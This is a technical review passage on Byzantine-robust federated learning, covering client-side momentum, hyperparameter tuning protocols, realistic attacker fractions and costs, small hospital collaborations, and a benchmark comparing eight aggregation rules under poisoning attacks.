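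### How momentum reduces the noise

The size of the spread matters only relative to the gradient. The variance-to-norm ratio divides the variance of one client's gradient estimate $g$, summed over all coordinates, by the squared length of its mean:

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert g-\mathbb{E}g\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbb{E}g\rVert^2}$$

With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, Krum's proof needs $r$ to be below about 1/134.

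With momentum, a client keeps its previous message, shrinks it by a factor $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and adds the new gradient:

$$m_t = g_t + \mu\,m_{t-1}$$

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), a preprint by the same three researchers, compares the ratio with momentum at the server and at the clients. Let $V_u$ be the variance of a client's gradient in round $u$ and $\nabla_u$ the true gradient in that round. For a given path of the model, the ratio of the messages that clients send is

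$$r_t^{\text{client}} = \frac{\sum_{u\le t}\mu^{2(t-u)}\,V_u}{\bigl\lVert\sum_{u\le t}\mu^{t-u}\,\nabla_u\bigr\rVert^2}$$

The noise is independent from round to round, so it partly cancels in the sum. The true gradients reinforce each other as long as they point in similar directions. If the gradient and the noise level hold steady for many rounds, the formula reduces to

$$r^{\text{client}} = \frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu}\,r$$

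At $\mu=0.9$ the variance of each message rises about fivefold, but the squared length of its mean rises a hundredfold, so the ratio of variance to squared length falls by a factor of 19. At $\mu=0.99$ it falls by a factor of 199, which would satisfy Krum's condition in the 20-client example even if each client's raw error were as large as the gradient.

A server can also apply momentum after aggregating the updates. Under plain averaging, this gives the same result as applying momentum at the clients, because averaging and momentum are both sums and their order doesn't matter, but under the median it does. Five ALIE attackers among 20 clients shift the median by $0.25\sigma$ in the same direction every round, and server-side momentum of 0.9 lets these shifts build up to $2.5\sigma$. If the clients apply the momentum, the honest messages have a standard deviation of only $2.3\sigma$, so the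 same attack shifts the median by about $0.57\sigma$. The honest mean grows tenfold in both cases.

Momentum can also make the ratio worse. If successive true gradients are perpendicular, the ratio doesn't change. If the gradient reverses every round, momentum of 0.9 raises the ratio by a factor of 19, because the signal cancels faster than the noise. A learning rate that is too high can cause these reversals by making the model jump back and forth across the minimum. The benefit of client-side momentum therefore depends on the learning rate.

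### What the 3,680 runs found

The experiments tested two attacks, ALIE and IPM, against six defences. Where an attack lowered the highest observed accuracy by at least 20%, moving momentum to the clients consistently raised that accuracy. In more than 60% of those cases, it recovered at least 20%. The earlier preprint covered only 88 configurations and three defences.

The direction of the effect is well supported because it held across so many settings, but its size is harder to judge. In up to two fifths of the serious cases, the recovery was below 20%, and even a 20% recovery can leave a model far less accurate than it would be without an attack. Accuracy here also means the highest accuracy reached during training, not the final accuracy.

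Karimireddy and colleagues arrived at the same remedy in 2021 after proving a lower bound for rules that do not track clients from one round to the next. Momentum carries a client's history into its current message. They also prove that if honest clients send momentum and the server applies centered clipping, the error on IID data keeps shrinking as training gets longer, provided the corruption fraction is small enough. In longer runs, clients use a momentum factor closer to 1, which leaves less noise in each message. The server can then clip more tightly, so the attacker can distort the aggregate less.

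### Differences that do not average out

Momentum reduces noise that changes from round to round. On non-IID data, clients also disagree because they hold different data, and that disagreement persists across rounds. For example, a client with mostly cat images sends gradients skewed toward cats in every round. If mini-batch noise and differences in data each account for half of the variance between clients, momentum of 0.9 cuts the total variance by only 47%, however long the gradient stays steady, compared with 95% on IID data.

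The same limit appears in a theorem by Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*. Their method, Byz-NSGDM, has clients send momentum, and the server divides the aggregate by its own length before taking a step. Over $K$ rounds, every term in their error bound shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-1/4}$, except one:

$$4\kappa\zeta$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how much the honest clients' true gradients differ, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule and is smaller for more robust rules. Running more rounds doesn't change this term, but it is zero if all the honest clients have the same true gradient.

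Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, compared momentum at the server with momentum at the clients on IID and non-IID data, using Krum as the default aggregation rule. On IID CIFAR-10, 30% of the workers were Byzantine and sent the honest mean with its sign reversed. The standard client-side method reached 52% accuracy in about 3,600 steps, while plain SGD and the two methods with ordinary ("heavy-ball") momentum at the server failed to reach it within 6,000. On non-IID CIFAR-10 under the same attack, the order reversed, and one server-side method beat its client-side counterpart by 5.9 points with 20% of the workers Byzantine and by 6.7 points with 30%. The client-side heavy-ball methods also did badly on non-IID MNIST under the Mimic attack.

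Xu and colleagues' method, Byrd-NAFL, uses Nesterov's momentum at the server. This variant gives the newest gradient more weight than ordinary momentum does. Byrd-NAFL reached 52% in the IID test in about 2,340 steps, faster than the client-side methods, so a method with server-side momentum can also survive this attack. Server-side momentum is also more practical when clients rarely participate, because a phone that joins one round in a hundred has no recent momentum to send, while the server always has its own.

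But Xu and colleagues also show that server-side momentum does not fix the weaknesses of the aggregation rule. When they paired Byrd-NAFL with other rules on MNIST and tested them against the ALIE, IPM, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, Krum collapsed under ALIE, and the trimmed mean and Bulyan collapsed under both ALIE and IPM. Only centered clipping reached high accuracy under all four attacks, and it did so without client-side momentum, though MNIST is an easy dataset.

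### Momentum changes the learning rate

Under the usual formula, momentum also lengthens the step. With a steady gradient, the effective learning rate is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{1-\mu}$$

so switching on momentum of 0.9 while leaving $\eta$ alone makes each step ten times longer. A test that does this changes two things at once. Some programs multiply the new gradient by $1-\mu$ to avoid the effect, and in those the same nominal learning rate gives a much shorter step.

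Xu and colleagues varied momentum and learning rate for Byrd-NAFL on MNIST with 40% of the workers Byzantine. At a momentum of 0.95, learning rates between 0.01 and 0.02 worked best, rates of 0.03 and above clearly lowered accuracy under sign flipping, and training collapsed at 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.01, momentum values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 give effective learning rates of 0.2, 1 and 10. Momentum of 0.99 made accuracy oscillate under sign flipping. Momentum of 0.999 reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing even without an attack, so anyone who tested it only under attack might wrongly blame the aggregation rule.

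Their theorem for server-side Nesterov momentum is consistent with this. At a fixed learning rate, adding momentum of 0.95 makes the part of the error bound due to the starting point 20 times smaller but the permanent part 742 times larger. Real errors need not grow that much, since these are upper bounds, but the bounds explain why a setting that speeds up early training can hurt later.

Bolatov and colleagues ran a fuller grid for Byz-NSGDM, with seven momentum values from 0 to 0.99 and six starting learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5. They trained on non-IID MNIST with 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, under a sign-flipping attack, and used the geometric median for aggregation. They repeated each of the 42 settings with three seeds. Momentum between 0.9 and 0.99 consistently beat lower values. No single learning rate was best at every momentum value.

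The grid covers one method, but the paper reports that the others needed different learning rates. Byz-NSGDM and ordinary momentum with a decaying learning rate usually worked best with starting rates between 0.1 and 1, while momentum with a constant rate needed smaller ones. This difference comes largely from the methods themselves. Under a schedule that divides the starting rate by $\sqrt{k}$ in round $k$, a rate of 0.5 falls to about 0.013 by the end of the 1,500 iterations. In Byz-NSGDM, the learning rate also sets the length of each step directly, regardless of the gradient's size. Using the same starting rate for all three would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

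The learning rates that Xu and colleagues selected show the same thing across more methods:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sentiment140 (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Heavy-ball momentum at the server | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Heavy-ball momentum at the clients | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Byz-AdaVR-EF21 (Adam-type momentum at the clients) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
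| Byrd-NAFL | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The best learning rate for client-side heavy-ball momentum is two to five times that for the server-side version. For Byz-AdaVR-EF21, the search selected the smallest available value on all three datasets, so the best rate may lie below the range tested.

### Four ways to tune a comparison

There are four common protocols for choosing these settings when comparing aggregation rules, and each makes a different assumption about what the defender knows.

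| Protocol | What the defender must know | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Published defaults | Nothing about this task or this attack | Rules with few settings, and rules first tested on a similar task |
| Tuning without an attack | How training goes when every client is honest | Rules that learn fast on clean data, even if their settings are fragile |
| Tuning separately for each attack | Which attack is coming | Rules that can survive each attack, but only with different settings |
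| Tuning once for the worst attack | A complete list of plausible attacks | Rules for which one setting works against the whole list |

The choice of protocol can reverse the ranking of two rules. In the invented example below, each rule has two possible learning rates and is tested against two attacks.

| Rule and learning rate | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule P, 0.1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
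| Rule P, 0.01 | 84% | 78% | 50% |
| Rule Q, 0.1 | 88% | 66% | 68% |
| Rule Q, 0.01 | 82% | 70% | 62% |

With separate tuning for each attack, P reaches at least 78% accuracy and Q at least 68%, so P is 10 points better. With one setting for both attacks, the highest worst-case accuracy is 50% for P and 66% for Q, so Q is 16 points better. Tuning on clean data gives both rules a learning rate of 0.1, and P's worst-case accuracy drops to 40%.

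Using published defaults takes the least work, but they carry over badly to new tasks. A clipping radius chosen for one network can be far too large or too small for another, while the median has no such setting. Defaults especially favor a newly proposed method, because its inventors chose its settings on the task in the paper, while the methods it is compared with use settings chosen elsewhere.

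Tuning without an attack is closer to what a real operator could do, though it still requires a training run known to be free of attackers. The risk is that it favors settings that train quickly on clean data over settings that withstand attacks. In the Bulyan experiments on MNIST, Krum withstood the attack only at the lower learning rate, and tuning on clean data would tend to select the higher one because it trains faster.

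Bolatov and colleagues come closest to tuning for each attack. In their MNIST experiments, they picked a separate learning rate for every combination of attack, aggregation rule and training method. Under sign flipping, Byz-NSGDM reached about 86%, against about 82% for momentum with a decaying rate and 77% to 79% for momentum with a constant rate. Each rival method also had its own learning rates, so a careless choice of rate probably doesn't explain the gap. Under label flipping and the paper's version of Mimic, the methods did about equally well. An operator would need to know the attack in advance to reproduce these numbers, so they are best read as upper limits on what each method can achieve.

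The fourth protocol matches the purpose of a robust rule, which has to work before anyone knows what the attackers will send. Xu and colleagues recommend a simple form of it, tuning the learning rate and momentum for the rule in use under the most severe attack expected. They tuned every method on each dataset under sign flipping, with the same candidate values for all. This is fairer than using defaults, but the results depend heavily on guessing the worst attack correctly. Byz-AdaVR-EF21 reached 62.5% on IID CIFAR-10 under sign flipping with 20% of the workers Byzantine, but only 11.4% under label flipping, barely better than guessing. Krum, their default rule, had looked the most stable of four rules under three attacks, but then collapsed under ALIE.

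Xu and colleagues list one chosen setting per method and dataset, not one for each aggregation rule, so their comparison of rules may favour Krum. They also chose the settings by test accuracy, on the same examples that they used to report results. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap by setting aside 10% of each dataset for validation and another 10% for the final test.

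Their paper introduces FedLAW, which learns a weight for each client during training, and tests it with 200 clients and five attacks. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10, with 40% of the clients running a reversed-gradient attack, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best rival 56.2%. The geometric median and centered clipping diverged, which may mean that the rules failed or that the steps were too long. It would be worth trying a lower learning rate before concluding that the rules failed.

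Even more oddly, Parsa and colleagues report Bulyan as FedLAW's best rival under label flipping with 40% malicious clients, at 62.2% against FedLAW's 70.5%. Standard Bulyan allows for at most 49 attackers among 200 clients, and this test had 80, so the rule must have run with a lower assumed number of attackers or in a modified form. Either choice affects the comparison.

All four protocols concern the defender's settings, but the honest clients' training settings matter even without a defence. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) varied the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs under backdoor attacks, which change the model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A3FL, a strong attack, creates a backdoor that is usually hard to remove once the attackers have left. Its 50%-lifespan is how long the backdoor keeps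 working at least half the time. Better settings shortened this by 98.6%, equivalent to a cut from 1,000 rounds to 14, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The Bochum researchers argue that much of the literature picks honest clients' settings ad hoc, which makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they would with well-chosen settings. If so, a benchmark can attribute protection to a new defence when a better learning rate alone would have provided it. Their evidence concerns backdoors, and the same changes may affect attacks on overall accuracy differently. For example, larger batches narrow the spread of honest clients' updates, which limits how far ALIE's malicious updates can deviate while staying within that spread.

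## How many clients to corrupt: tests at production scale

Most of the tests described so far made between 15% and nearly half of the clients Byzantine. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two co-authors from Google Research argue that no attacker could control that share of a large commercial service's clients, and that even plain averaging holds up at realistic fractions. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had earlier designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks.

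### What an attacker could plausibly control

Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly address cross-device learning, in which a service has thousands to billions of clients, such as phones, and samples a few of them each round. Earlier work on untargeted attacks usually simulated 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically corrupt at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each phone's software, whereas data poisoning only requires feeding the phone bad data.

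Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that each phone costs about $25, and the attacker must also get around the phone's security, avoid Google's abuse detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control 10% or more of the clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

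In a service with a million clients, 20% is 200,000 devices. An attacker who enrols newly bought phones needs 250,000 to reach that share, because each one also enlarges the total. At $25 each, they cost $6.25 million. Reaching 20% of a service with 10,000 clients costs $62,500, so an attacker may be able to afford a fraction of a small app's clients that would be absurd for Gboard.

The two ceilings come from surveys and discussion among experts, so they are informed guesses, not counts of compromised phones. For a million clients, 0.01% is 100 phones, worth $2,500. The hardware is cheap at that scale, so the case for such a low ceiling depends on how hard it is to run the attack undetected.

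### Averaging and norm bounding with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three datasets, all non-IID: FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10, and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes). Clients made two to five passes over their data before sending an update. The data-poisoning attackers flipped labels and trained on up to 1,000 times as many examples as an ordinary client holds. The model-poisoning attackers trained the model to do worse, then rescaled the update to suit the server's aggregation rule.

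The table gives the accuracies that they report for plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST row comes from the paper's introduction, but the losses in its detailed results are about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. The CIFAR-10 result is for 0.01% of 1,000 clients, which is a tenth of a client, so a fixed set of attackers can't have produced it.

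The accuracy measure matters more, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training, which hides a late collapse. Against plain averaging, the model-poisoning attacker multiplies its update by a number such as $10^{20}$, and they acknowledge that a single selected attacker then stops all further learning. With 0.01% of clients compromised, a round of 50 clients includes an attacker about once in 200 rounds, so the chance of at least one over the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test is about 92%. The result shows that a server can often train a decent model before an attacker is first selected, which helps only if the server detects the damage and restores a saved copy.

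Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems may sample up to 5,000 clients at a time. If 0.01% of clients were compromised, about 39% of rounds that size would contain at least one attacker.

The evidence for norm bounding is stronger. Under this rule, the server shortens every update longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then averages the results, which is equivalent to one step of centered clipping started at zero. One malicious client in a round of 50 can therefore move the aggregate by at most $\tau/50$. With up to 1% of clients malicious, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all lost less than a point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, the model lost nothing with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean but just under 5 points with norm bounding, evidently because small changes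 to the aggregate can still add up.

Norm bounding requires about as much server computation as averaging. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 updates. Some rules also lower accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. If attackers are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues believe, Krum lowers accuracy far more than the attacks do.

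### Fake clients are cheaper than compromised ones

All this assumes that the service can keep out fake clients. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept this for Gboard and Siri but doubt it for applications built on less secure software. An attacker can run many emulated phones on one computer. Mozaffari and colleagues price a hijacked device at $1 and assume that 1 in 100 has the target app and its data, so a compromised client with real data costs $100 and a fake one costs $1.

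Fake clients have no real data, so they attack crudely, by pushing the model towards a randomly initialised one. Mozaffari and colleagues also propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the synthetic images to many fake clients. The fake clients can then estimate what honest updates look like and tailor their own updates to the aggregation rule.

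The experiments covered malicious fractions of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 initial clients and on FEMNIST with 3,400. The server sampled 25 clients per round. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with 10% of clients malicious, again as the highest accuracy during training.

| Rule | No attack | 112 fake clients, $112 | 5 compromised and 106 fake, $500 | 100 compromised, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
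| Median | 76.1% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 43.9% | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 82.1% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| Norm bounding, τ = 0.5 | 78.9% | 52.5% | 44.8% | 41.7% |
| Norm bounding, τ = 2 | 83.7% | 25.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The hybrid attack, which combines five compromised real clients with fake ones, does nearly as much damage as 100 compromised clients. Multi-Krum filters out the crude fake clients almost completely, but not those with synthetic data. The image generator is essential to the attack, since Multi-Krum still reached 76.9% accuracy when the fake clients only reused the five real clients' images.

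Norm bounding works very well when 1% of clients are corrupted but fails badly at 10%. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, but the server scales malicious updates down only to the threshold $\tau$. After about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds, each malicious update was larger than an honest one. A smaller threshold limits the damage but lowers accuracy by about 5 points when there is no attack.

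The losses were much smaller on FEMNIST, where the same rules lost between 5 and 9 points with 10% of clients compromised. The severity of a test therefore depends on more than the fraction of clients compromised.

Mozaffari and colleagues did not test corrupted shares below 5%, so their results do not contradict the finding that simple defences suffice at 0.1%. The dispute is over whether a given service can verify its clients. At $1 per device, the 250,000 fake clients needed to make up 20% of the million-client service would cost $250,000 instead of $6.25 million, and emulators could lower the price further.

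### When chance gives attackers a majority

Random sampling protects plain averaging when a small fraction of clients is corrupted, because most rounds then include no attacker. If the fraction is large, attackers can by chance make up a majority of the sampled clients, as in the earlier example of 5 clients drawn from 20.

Take the million-client service with 20% of its clients malicious, and let the server draw 25 per round. On average 5 are malicious, but the number varies. The attackers have a majority when there are at least 13:

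$$P(X\ge 13)=\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{25-k}\approx 0.00037$$

This happens in about one round in 2,700, so over 2,000 rounds, the length of the CIFAR-10 runs in *Fake or Compromised?*, the chance of at least one is about 52%. In such a round, the attackers can make the median return almost anything, although norm bounding would still limit the size of the step.

When 30% of clients are malicious, the probability of a malicious majority rises to 1.7% per round, or about 35 rounds in 2,000. At 5%, it is about 4 in 100 billion. The risk of a malicious majority is therefore a serious objection to sampling few clients per round at the malicious fractions common in benchmarks, but it is irrelevant at the fractions Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

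### A few hospitals

In cross-silo learning there may be so few clients that low fractions are impossible. One bad hospital among five is already 20%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning implausible when the clients are institutions, because institutions sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. They tested data poisoning with 50 institutions and found no effect even under plain averaging. But hospitals can also send bad updates by accident, through a miscalibrated scanner or a labelling mistake, and medical collaborations usually involve far fewer than 50 institutions.

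Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on three medical datasets that keep the real divisions between institutions. The datasets cover heart disease at 4 hospitals, breast cancer survival in 6 regions, and skin lesions (ISIC) at 6 centres. Each institution and each pair of institutions took a turn as the attacker. The study included 54,214 training runs.

Some rules cannot be used with so few clients. The row below for five hospitals follows from the same conditions, though Malkani tested only groups of four and six.

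| Hospitals | Bad | Corruption fraction | Robust rules whose conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | Median, trimmed mean (identical to the median), geometric median, centered clipping |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | Median, trimmed mean, geometric median, centered clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | Median, trimmed mean, geometric median, centered clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | Median, trimmed mean (identical to the median), geometric median, centered clipping |

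Some attacks also break down. With one attacker among four or six clients, the original ALIE formula gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the exact mean. In a benchmark, this run would count as an attack survived.

Hospitals also differ greatly in size. The largest ISIC centre holds 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights updates by the amount of data, the weighted median returns that centre's update, and the other five have almost no influence even when every centre is honest.

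When a large hospital turns malicious, both the attack and the loss of that hospital's honest data can hurt the model. Malkani separated the two effects by training again without the hospital. The table shows the points lost to each cause; a negative number is a gain.

| Rule | Heart, largest hospital: missing data | Heart: attack | ISIC, largest centre: missing data | ISIC: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
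| Plain mean, equal weights | 8.2 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median, equal weights | 19.1 | −0.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | 4.5 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centered clipping, equal weights | 19.0 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centered clipping, weighted by data | 3.1 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

On the heart data, the unweighted median blocks the attack completely but still loses 19 points, because 41% of the training data is lost. Without a control for the missing data, this loss would look like a failure of the median. On ISIC, weighting clients by the amount of data they hold gives the attacker control of the median, and accuracy falls to about 12%, close to guessing.

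On the heart data, the unweighted robust rules ended at 64.1% to 65.0% on average across all attackers and attacks, and the unweighted plain mean ended at 64.3%, so the defences barely helped. On the other two datasets they clearly reduced the damage. All the models were linear, and the breast cancer test set contains only 32 deaths, so the exact figures may not carry over to deep networks or larger cohorts.

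Robust rules can also suppress honest hospitals whose patients are unusual. On the heart data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, had about half the influence an equal split would give it under the unweighted median, and none under the weighted one. On ISIC, the unweighted median instead halved the influence of the largest centre, because its updates lay farthest from the rest. Balanced accuracy (the average over lesion types) fell from 49.6% to 44.3% with no attacker present. Unweighted centered clipping, which shortens outliers instead of removing them, reached 49.4%.

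### Assuming the wrong number of attackers

A result from Chen, Zhang and Huang's *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that this suppression is partly unavoidable. Let $f$ be the true number of attackers and $\hat f$ the number the server assumes. They call a rule robust to $\hat f$ attackers if its squared error is at most a constant $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest clients' updates, whichever $n-\hat f$ clients are honest.

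Suppose five honest hospitals train together and the server guards against one attacker. Four send 0 and the fifth, with unusual patients, sends 1. The fifth might be the attacker, in which case the honest updates have no variance and the rule must return exactly 0. But the true mean is 0.2. The squared error is 0.04 and the variance of the five updates is 0.16, so $\kappa$ is at least 1/4. In general, when $\hat f \ge f$,

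$$\kappa \ \ge\ \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

The bound grows with the number of attackers the server assumes, even if the actual number is smaller. Chen and colleagues prove that the error left after long training can grow in the same way, multiplied by how much the honest clients' gradients differ. If the server assumes too few attackers, training can diverge.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The attackers, where there were any, sent random noise.

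| Attackers assumed | None present, very uneven data (α = 0.1) | None present, nearly even data (α = 10) | 4 present, very uneven data | 4 present, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

If the server assumes three attackers when there are four, it drops the three highest and three lowest values in every coordinate. A noise value can then survive only where all four fall on the same side, which happens in about one coordinate in eight, but this was enough to ruin the model. Assuming five attackers instead of four lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on the most uneven data and by almost nothing on nearly even data, so it is better to overestimate the number of attackers when it is uncertain.

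Overestimating the number of attackers still lowers accuracy on uneven data. At $\alpha=0.1$, guarding against three attackers among 16 clients when there were none lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Three of 16 is about 19%, close to the usual benchmark fraction. A phone service that assumed 20% attackers when the true share was 0.01% could lose more accuracy to the defence than to the attack.

Random sampling makes the number of attackers harder to guess, because it changes from round to round. In the example with 20% malicious clients and 25 sampled, a server that assumes five attackers underestimates the number in 38% of rounds, and it has to assume ten to bring that below 1%. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier convergence proof for sampled clients likewise requires the server to assume a higher share of attackers than the true one. Mozaffari and colleagues avoided the problem by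 giving the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum the exact number of attackers in every round, which no real server could know.

The median doesn't require the server to assume a number of attackers, but it has the same drawback. With 16 clients, it averages the middle two values in each coordinate, just as the trimmed mean does when the server assumes seven attackers.

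## Eight rules under the same conditions: Li, Ngai and Voigt, and Blades

In the early years, each robust rule was known mainly from the paper that introduced it, and its inventors chose the datasets and attacks. Li and colleagues tested eight rules with the same tasks, networks, learning rates and attacks. The study was published in 2023, and its figures are best treated as historical results. The clients used no momentum, and none of the attacks in the main comparison included a search for the most damaging strength.

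### The test and its main table

Li and colleagues simulated 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and all 20 took part in every round. They trained a two-layer perceptron on MNIST and a compact convolutional transformer, a small image network that partly uses the attention mechanism of language models, on CIFAR-10. They split each dataset among the clients in two ways, at random and with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. FedSGD ran for 6,000 rounds and FedAvg for 600 rounds of 50 local steps, so each client took five times as many training steps under FedAvg.

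The rules were Krum, the geometric median, AutoGM, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, centered clipping, Clustering and ClippedClustering. AutoGM is a geometric median in which the server also adjusts each client's weight. The five attacks were Gaussian noise, sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE and IPM. IPM ran at two strengths, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 100$.

Counting plain averaging and the runs without an attack, the main table holds 504 accuracies. The paper mentions no repeated runs, so each figure probably comes from one. Here is part of the table, for FedSGD, in percent:

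| Rule | CIFAR-10 IID, no attack | CIFAR-10 non-IID, no attack | CIFAR-10 IID, ALIE | CIFAR-10 IID, IPM ε = 100 | MNIST IID, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.35 | 81.15 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 96.98 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 50.60 | 95.96 |
| Geometric median | 63.25 | 17.09 | 26.21 | 36.79 | 95.96 |
| AutoGM | 66.16 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 66.69 | 95.96 |
| Median | 78.78 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 33.31 | 96.11 |
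| Trimmed mean | 82.06 | 80.98 | 10.00 | 34.97 | 96.27 |
| Centered clipping | 82.21 | 53.44 | 38.81 | 8.76 | 96.98 |
| Clustering | 81.80 | 79.37 | 77.48 | 10.00 | 97.00 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.58 | 76.83 | 10.00 | 81.32 | 96.93 |

### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

On IID CIFAR-10 without attackers, Krum ended almost 15 points below plain averaging. Krum uses one client's gradient, computed on 64 images, while the average uses gradients from 1,280. Under FedAvg the gap narrowed to about 8 points, because 50 local steps make each client's update less noisy.

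The median lost less than 4 points. It can differ from the mean even on IID data if the honest gradients are skewed. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding more clients does not remove the difference.

The geometric median's 19-point loss is harder to explain. In a large model, honest IID updates lie at roughly equal distances from their mean, so the geometric median should be close to the mean. Li and colleagues suggest that their distance-based rules tend to select a single update. Krum does this by design, but a geometric median need not be one of the submitted updates. If the program's approximation stopped at one of them, some of the loss could come from the code rather than the rule.

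On MNIST without an attack, the trimmed mean matches the accuracy of plain averaging to the hundredth of a point in all four combinations of data split and training algorithm. Such a close match is suspicious, and probably arose because the server was set to expect no attackers and so trimmed nothing. If so, the study never measured how much trimming reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues later found the reduction to be considerable on uneven data.

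On CIFAR-10 the trimmed mean and the plain mean differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points. If the two were the same function, that difference is a rough measure of how much accuracy varies between runs by chance, and smaller gaps in the table are not evidence that one rule is better than another.

### The collapse on uneven data

With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and still no attacker, Krum, AutoGM and the median fell to 10.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing, while plain averaging reached 81.15%.

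Krum fails because every client lacks some of the classes, so in each round the server follows a gradient computed without them. The median fails because it can exclude the few clients that hold a given class. If only 3 of the 20 clients hold pictures of trucks, those three push the weights that matter for recognising trucks one way, while the other 17 push them slightly the other way or hardly at all. The median then falls among the 17, whereas the average still includes the three. The collapse was less complete under FedAvg, where Krum reached 27.09% and the median 57.62%, against 63.35% for plain averaging.

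The trimmed mean scored 80.98% without an attack but fell to 10.00% under all six attack settings, including IPM at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which barely affected plain averaging (79.44%). With five attackers present, the server presumably removed the five highest and five lowest values in every coordinate, and on data this uneven the trimming itself seems to have caused most of the drop.

Some rules did better under attack than without one. On non-IID MNIST with FedSGD, the ALIE attack raised Krum's accuracy from 78.57% to 93.82% and the geometric median's from 57.59% to 93.74%. The ALIE vector is the mean of all honest updates plus a shift. On MNIST the shift does little damage, so a server that adopts the attackers' vector gets something close to the plain average, with every class represented. The higher accuracy is evidence of how badly these rules do without an attack, even though a benchmark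 counts it as a successful defence.

Li and colleagues describe no separate attack settings for the non-IID runs. ALIE and IPM do more damage on such data when recalibrated for it, so these columns may still overstate how robust the rules are.

### ALIE, MNIST and the batch size

Under ALIE, every rule stayed above 95% accuracy on IID MNIST. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, the plain mean and six of the eight robust rules fell to 10.00% or not far above it, and only Clustering kept a usable model. ALIE's shift is a multiple of the spread among honest updates. Small networks on MNIST produce less noisy gradients than image networks on CIFAR-10, so the shift is smaller and MNIST alone is a weak test of a defence against ALIE.

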